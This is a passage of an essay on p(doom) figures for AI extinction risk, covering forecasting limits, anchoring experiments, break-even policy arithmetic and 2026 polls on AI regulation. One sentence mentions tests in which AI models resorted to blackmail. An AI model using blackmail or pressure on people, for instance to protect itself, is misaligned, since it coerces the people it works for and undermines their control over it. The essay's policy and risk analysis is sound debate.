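People often trust forecasters because of their records. Suppose two forecasters predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred chance. How many predictions would it take to see that she is the worse forecaster?

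Her floor, ε, is 0.01 here, and a share ε of events have probabilities below it. On those events her average penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard measure of accuracy, is of order ε, so her disadvantage over all events is of order ε². Chance variation in an average of *N* scores shrinks as 1/√*N*. For this variation to be smaller than ε², *N* must be around 1/ε⁴, or 100 million predictions. Under the Brier score, another common measure, *N* must be around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

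No human forecaster will ever make that many predictions, so somebody who wildly overestimates rare disasters can have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters have an incentive to guess high, because the logarithmic scoring rule sets an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens. They also suspect selection bias, since people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Within the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) can signal commitment.

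This is a strong argument against relying on the difference between 1 percent and one in a million, but a weaker one against relying on the difference between 10 percent and 95. Events with a 10 or 95 percent chance are common, so a forecaster who says "95 percent" too readily will soon have a bad record. But no record can show whether skill at predicting elections carries over to superintelligence, and that problem applies to Yudkowsky, Hubinger and LeCun alike.

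Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, and should not restrict AI development. One reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is a forecast without a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a political principle, and the mathematics alone gives a reader who rejects it no reason to oppose restrictions.

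Disagreement can even be a reason for a fairly high estimate. A listener with no idea how to judge the arguments might give a one in ten chance that Yudkowsky's 95 percent is right and a nine in ten chance that LeCun's 0.01 percent is. The average is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 9.5 percent, which is close to Hubinger's estimate. A listener who took the disagreement to mean that every number is arbitrary would refuse to assign the weights.

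### Worried people who dislike the question

Some of the sharpest objections to p(doom) come from people who think the danger is real. Yudkowsky advised in 2008 against using non-numerical procedures to produce what look like numerical probabilities. He has since proposed asking people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Others on LessWrong objected that this question treats prevention as all or nothing and doesn't specify who would carry out the policy.

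Their complaints about p(doom) itself are mostly that a single figure hides details, such as which catastrophe the speaker has in mind, whereas "I'm worried about AI" is obviously vague. A probability can also make the future sound as if nobody could change it. And some people use the number to sort others into camps and dismiss anyone whose figure they think is too high or too low.

The blogger titotal, a sceptic, questions the moderate numbers in particular. In titotal's example, a friend called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, estimates the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to sound 99 percent sure that it won't, so he says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700. An estimate can also become the "moderate" position because one respected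 thinker says 5 percent and others defer to it. If that thinker had said 0.1 percent, that might have become the moderate position instead.

If titotal is right, a moderate estimate is easier to dismiss as arbitrary than an extreme one. Someone who says "95 percent" must have an argument for it, even if it is a bad one, but listeners can't tell whether "10 percent" came from careful thought or was just a cautious guess.

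People who defend asking for p(doom) don't expect a precise answer. The host of a debate show about AI risk uses the number to learn roughly one thing, whether a person thinks the danger is serious or negligible. When he hosted Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, he found their disagreement much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90 percent and Ball less than 0.1 percent. Another defender noted that many safety researchers are so cheerful in person that nobody would guess they expect disaster without asking them for a number. If p(doom) is read this roughly, Hubinger and Yudkowsky are giving nearly the same answer, and the gap between 10 and 95 percent matters much less than the gap between 10 and 0.01 percent.

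AI Impacts defends its survey in a similar way, without claiming that researchers' guesses are reliable. People used to say that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and AI Impacts would rather they used the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

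There is evidence that numbers communicate probabilities better than words. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin compared probabilities expressed in words, in numbers and in both. With numbers, people's interpretations were closer to the official meanings, and people distinguished high from low probabilities more clearly. The Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities, cites a four-year study of geopolitical forecasting in which asking experts for numbers added useful information. Unlike geopolitical forecasts, however, forecasts of extinction can't be checked against events.

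### How listeners react when experts disagree

None of this shows that the public finds p(doom) arbitrary. Some commentators do, including Shendruk, but a commentator who dismisses every figure may have been sceptical to begin with.

Experiments in other fields suggest that open disagreement among experts reduces trust in them, while admitting uncertainty usually doesn't. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 articles on how the public responds to scientific uncertainty and found that disagreement and controversy tended to have negative effects, whereas error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, and found that giving a numerical range alongside a fact reduced trust only slightly. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found in a survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans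 that even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental policy.

If these results carry over to AI, Hinton loses little credibility by saying "10 to 20 percent" instead of a single figure, while a televised argument between Yudkowsky and LeCun probably makes everyone who quotes a number less credible. The analogy is limited because the experts in those studies usually disagreed about a question that science could settle, and a listener may expect less agreement about something that has never happened. The studies also didn't involve estimates that differ by a factor of thousands.

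The Harvard event provides a little evidence about AI specifically. The audience's confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, even though they heard counterarguments put to Soares. It should have fallen if conflicting claims made people feel that nobody knows anything. But this was a mild test because the audience heard only one side's advocate, and people who choose to attend such a talk are less likely than most to decide that the question can't be answered.

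If listeners did give up on the numbers, some speakers' arguments would be weakened more than others. Hinton's image of the overturning car depends on the 10 percent figure. A speaker who describes the tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail gives listeners a reason to worry even if they don't accept anybody's probability.

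## From a probability to support for a policy

A listener who raises their estimate after hearing "95 percent" helps a proposal such as compulsory testing only if their choices change too. Two sets of experiments, neither about AI, gave different results. In medical experiments, a high number changed people's estimates a great deal but did not change their choices. In mock trials, where the choice is itself a number, high figures had a large effect on what people chose.

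### A higher estimate, the same treatment

In one of two experiments, Brewer and colleagues recruited HIV-positive people at a New York charity's dining facility and analysed 81 sets of answers. Each participant imagined that a condom had broken during sex with an HIV-negative partner. Some said whether the partner's chance of infection was above or below 1 percent, and others whether it was above or below 90 percent. All participants then estimated the chance and chose what to recommend, which the researchers scored from 1 (no medical attention) to 4 (preventive drugs).

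In the other experiment, 174 family doctors in Iowa read about a woman who might have a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. They also considered a probability of either 1 or 90 percent, gave their own estimate and chose the next steps, which were scored from 1 (wait) to 3 (treat or hospitalise).

The last three columns give standardised coefficients. Zero means no link, and a negative number means that the higher anchor went with milder treatment.

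| Group | Mean estimate after 1 percent | Mean estimate after 90 percent | Anchor and estimate | Anchor and treatment | Anchor and treatment, estimate held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 43% | 64% | 0.29 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Doctors | 23% | 53% | 0.51 | −0.01 | −0.24 |

The anchors moved estimates by 21 and 30 points, but neither figure in the fifth column differs significantly from zero. Still, in both groups, people who gave higher estimates chose more aggressive treatment. Telling some doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers changed neither their estimates nor their treatment choices.

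The last column means that, among people who gave the same estimate, those who had seen the 1 percent anchor chose more aggressive treatment. Two doctors might both say 38 percent, one after considering 1 percent and the other after considering 90 percent. If each anchor shifts an estimate by 15 points, the first doctor would otherwise have said 53 percent and the second 23 percent. The first doctor is more worried and treats more aggressively, although both gave the same estimate.

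The coefficients fit together in the same way. Among patients who saw the same anchor, the link between estimate and treatment was 0.42. The higher anchor should therefore have increased treatment by 0.29 × 0.42, or 0.12, by raising estimates. Something else reduced it by 0.22, giving the −0.10 in the table. For the doctors, the two effects were 0.23 and −0.24, which almost cancel.

Brewer and colleagues favour scale distortion as the explanation, in which an estimate of 50 percent feels low after a figure of 90. On this view the anchor also brings alarming facts to mind, and the two effects cancel when people choose a treatment. The journal's editor suggested a simpler explanation, in which anchors don't affect choices. Instead, as in the example of the two doctors, an unmeasured trait such as a tendency to worry leads people both to give higher estimates and to choose more treatment. Brewer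 and colleagues could not rule this out, but noted that in other studies anchors had changed what consumers would pay and then what they chose. They rejected the idea that people knowingly corrected for the anchor, because doctors who expected a review would then have corrected more, and they did not.

If either explanation carries over to AI, a listener could raise their stated estimate from 3 percent to 15 percent and be no more willing to accept a costly law.

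The experiments were too small to exclude a modest effect. If an anchored estimate affected treatment as much as an ordinary difference of opinion between doctors, the correlation between anchor and treatment should have been about 0.17. The observed correlation was −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.15, which only just excludes that figure. The patients' result does not exclude the equivalent figure. The treatment scale was also coarse. For 112 of the 174 doctors, the most aggressive step was ordering a test, which can be sensible whether the estimated probability is 23 or 53 percent.

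An anchored estimate could also affect someone else's decision. Brewer and colleagues suggest that a doctor might pass a biased estimate to a patient, who then acts on it. A minister could act on an adviser's estimate of 30 percent without knowing that the adviser would have said 10 percent if they had not recently seen a higher figure. Nobody in these experiments took advice, so this is a guess.

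### When the decision is itself a number

Jurors who award damages and judges who set prison terms have to produce a number. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combines 93 results from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. Seeing an anchor moved people's decisions toward it by 0.58 standard deviations, compared with seeing none. The gap between people who saw high and low anchors was 0.91 standard deviations. Correcting for publication bias reduced these effects to 0.40 and 0.62, still substantial. Professionals moved slightly less than laypeople, but the difference could be due to chance.

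AI laws also contain numbers, such as the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei suggested, or the amount of computation above which the rules apply to a model. If the legal results carry over, the first figure that legislators discuss should influence the one they adopt. An advocate who demanded a two-year wait might get more than 90 days.

But the anchor in that case would be the proposed two years. In nearly all the legal studies, the anchor and the decision were on the same scale. A demand in dollars moved an award in dollars, and a prosecutor's request in months moved a sentence in months. A probability of 95 percent is on a different scale from a length of time, so the legal evidence supports the idea that extreme proposals move the details of a law but offers little support for the idea that extreme probabilities do.

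A high anchor may also change the details of a decision without changing the beliefs behind it. Bystranowski and colleagues cite experiments by Chapman and Bornstein in which a larger demand raised the damages jurors awarded without changing their view of how badly the plaintiff was hurt. In the medical experiments, by contrast, beliefs changed but choices did not. Like the jurors, a legislator might agree to a longer waiting period without coming to think that AI is more dangerous.

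Legal maximums had some of the largest effects (0.99, from only five results), with awards moving toward the cap. A clause that lets a regulator delay a model by "up to 90 days" might therefore lead to delays closer to 90 days than the regulator would otherwise have chosen. Counteroffers from defendants had a much weaker effect (0.24, from four results), so a company that answers a demand for a two-year delay with "two weeks" may not cancel the effect of the demand.

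### Asking for too much

Lawyers disagree about whether an outrageous damages demand backfires. Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* warns that it can, citing an experiment by Marti and Wissler in which mock jurors heard demands of $1.5 million, $15 million or $25 million. In the meta-analysis, anchors in the highest quarter had a smaller effect than moderate ones, relative to no anchor (0.19 against 0.59). However, the lower figure is based on only five results, and the difference was not statistically significant.

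A high anchor more often loses some of its pull than backfires. JD Supra's *Damages* describes research by a law professor named Campbell, who found some cases where a higher demand produced a lower award. More often, jurors awarded a smaller share of a larger demand. In one case they gave 65 percent of the low demand and 56 percent of the high one. If the demands had been $1 million and $5 million, the awards would have been $650,000 and $2.8 million, so the plaintiff who asked for more would still have received far more.

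An excessive demand can also lose a plaintiff the case. In a mock malpractice trial, jurors were slightly less likely to find the defendant liable when the plaintiff demanded $5 million rather than $250,000, but the awards rose so much that the plaintiff's average winnings still went up.

The AI equivalent of losing on liability would be a legislature passing nothing because it finds a proposed ban absurd. The trial suggests a small penalty of this kind, but jurors had to give a verdict, whereas Congress doesn't have to act. Negotiations are a closer match because either side can walk away, and ambitious opening offers made deals less likely in negotiations.

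### Which policies need a high probability

Some policies are worth adopting at a moderate estimate, so the people who propose them don't need anybody to believe the high one. A simple expected-loss calculation shows which. A policy is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk the policy removes, *L* is the loss if catastrophe happens and *C* is the policy's cost. Suppose the loss is 100 units and a policy removes a fifth of the risk. It is worth 0.10 × 0.2 × 100, or 2 units, to someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, and 18 units to someone who puts it at 90. If it costs 1 unit, both should support it. If it costs 10, only the second should.

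Dividing *C* by *r* × *L* gives the break-even probability, above which the policy is worthwhile. The table adds a ban that removes nine-tenths of the risk. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Net benefit at 10 percent | Net benefit at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap measure | 1 | 20% | 5% | +1 | +17 |
| Expensive measure | 10 | 20% | 50% | −8 | +8 |
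| Ban | 10 | 90% | 11% | −1 | +71 |

Only the expensive measure with a modest effect needs a high estimate to justify it. Compulsory testing belongs in the first row if it is as cheap as its supporters think, which Sacks disputes. A long halt that other countries ignored might belong in the second row, because it would be expensive and remove little of the risk.

A change in a listener's estimate should affect which policies they support only if it crosses a break-even point. Someone who goes from 3 percent to 8 should start supporting the cheap measure. Someone who goes from 10 percent to 40 has changed their estimate much more, but should still support the cheap measure and oppose the expensive one. This is another possible reason the doctors' treatment choices stayed the same when their estimates more than doubled.

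In the third row, a legislature has to choose between testing and the ban, and the ban has the larger net benefit at any estimate above about 13 percent. If Yudkowsky raises a listener's estimate from 10 percent to 15, the listener should therefore switch from testing to the ban. A high estimate can draw support away from the moderate proposal by raising listeners' own estimates.

The verdicts also depend on *L*. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the expensive measure breaks even at 5 percent, and someone with a moderate estimate should support it. So Christiano can consistently put the risk near 10 percent and want developers to halt part of their research. People who agree on 10 percent can disagree about almost any policy because they put different values on the future or on the benefits a delay would postpone.

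Someone with a high estimate can also have a low *r*. A person who thinks catastrophe is 90 percent likely, and that testing would remove only a hundredth of the risk, values testing at 0.9 units and should reject it at a cost of 1 unit. The "Doomsday" packet may have moved some readers in this direction.

### What Americans told pollsters

Polls from 2026 fit the distinction between cheap and expensive policies fairly well. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 86 percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. So at least 13 percent of adults supported the standards without reporting that concern, about half of everyone outside the concerned group.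 They may have had other reasons, since 52 percent of adults worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting by themselves.

Stricter measures had less support. When Quinnipiac asked what companies should do about the pace of development, 47 percent of respondents chose slowing down, and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most Americans also worried that AI would act on its own to harm people but wanted development slowed, not stopped.

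"Slow down" comes with no stated trade-off, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) notes that pollsters have rarely measured opinions on AI oversight against the trade-offs involved. The polling firm Public First included one in a survey for *Politico* on 13 to 15 September, which the Russian news agency Sputnik summarised. In that survey, 43 percent would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37 percent would take the risk to keep the lead.

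In the same survey, 17 percent thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity and another 46 percent called the risk large or moderate, for a total of 63 percent. Only 48 percent agreed with pausing the development of more advanced AI, while 31 percent wanted to continue. At least 15 percent of respondents therefore saw at least a moderate risk but did not back a pause. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the 63 percent figure alongside a call from Senator Chris Van Hollen for compulsory safeguards and testing.

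The survey took place during the week when two Anthropic employees' estimates of 10 percent were in the news. It can't show whether those estimates changed anyone's mind, because it included no comparable group that had not heard them.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the poll that comes closest to linking people's beliefs about extinction with their politics. Pollsters questioned 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

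This leaves about 2 percent of voters who held both views, or roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely. Of everyone else, 5 or 6 percent gave AI priority. The published figures are rounded, so even this small gap is uncertain. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made voters hardly more likely to treat it as a leading issue.

A voter can still support a law on something outside their top two issues. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that people who had heard of the extinction risk often supported a government-mandated pause, and so did some who had not. But people can be aware of a risk without thinking it likely. None of these results shows how support for a given policy rises as a person's stated probability goes from 5 percent to 20 or 90, and the claim about high estimates depends on that relationship.

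### Fear, hope and the belief that a policy will work

Experiments can show whether raising concern also raises support. After the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares found that people's estimates had risen, as had the share who *strongly* agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, from 73 to 85 percent. But people can agree that something is a priority without giving anything up, and the talk could have raised both answers without one causing the other.

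Feelings can also change without a detectable change in support for a policy. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested climate change messages, written as letters from a person living in 2050, on American parents. The letters increased readers' empathy with people living then, but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to related charities. On AI, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction mobilise the public poorly, and that warnings about nearer harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health, would work better.

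In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, people who read about extinction risk did support regulating AI more than a control group who had not, whether the text was fearful, hopeful or mixed in tone. The hopeful version raised support most, partly because it also made people think that regulation would work. The fearful version raised perceived risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

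In the formula, fear mainly raised *p*, while hope raised *p* a little less and also raised *r*. Support for an ordinary regulation can grow more when people come to believe it will work than when they see the risk as even higher, whereas support for a costly pause depends on people thinking the danger is great. The messages differed in tone, though, and did not compare one speaker's estimate of 95 percent with another's of 10 percent. A speaker who gives a high estimate and adds that only a worldwide ban can help may raise *p* but lower *r*, which could leave support for testing no higher than before.
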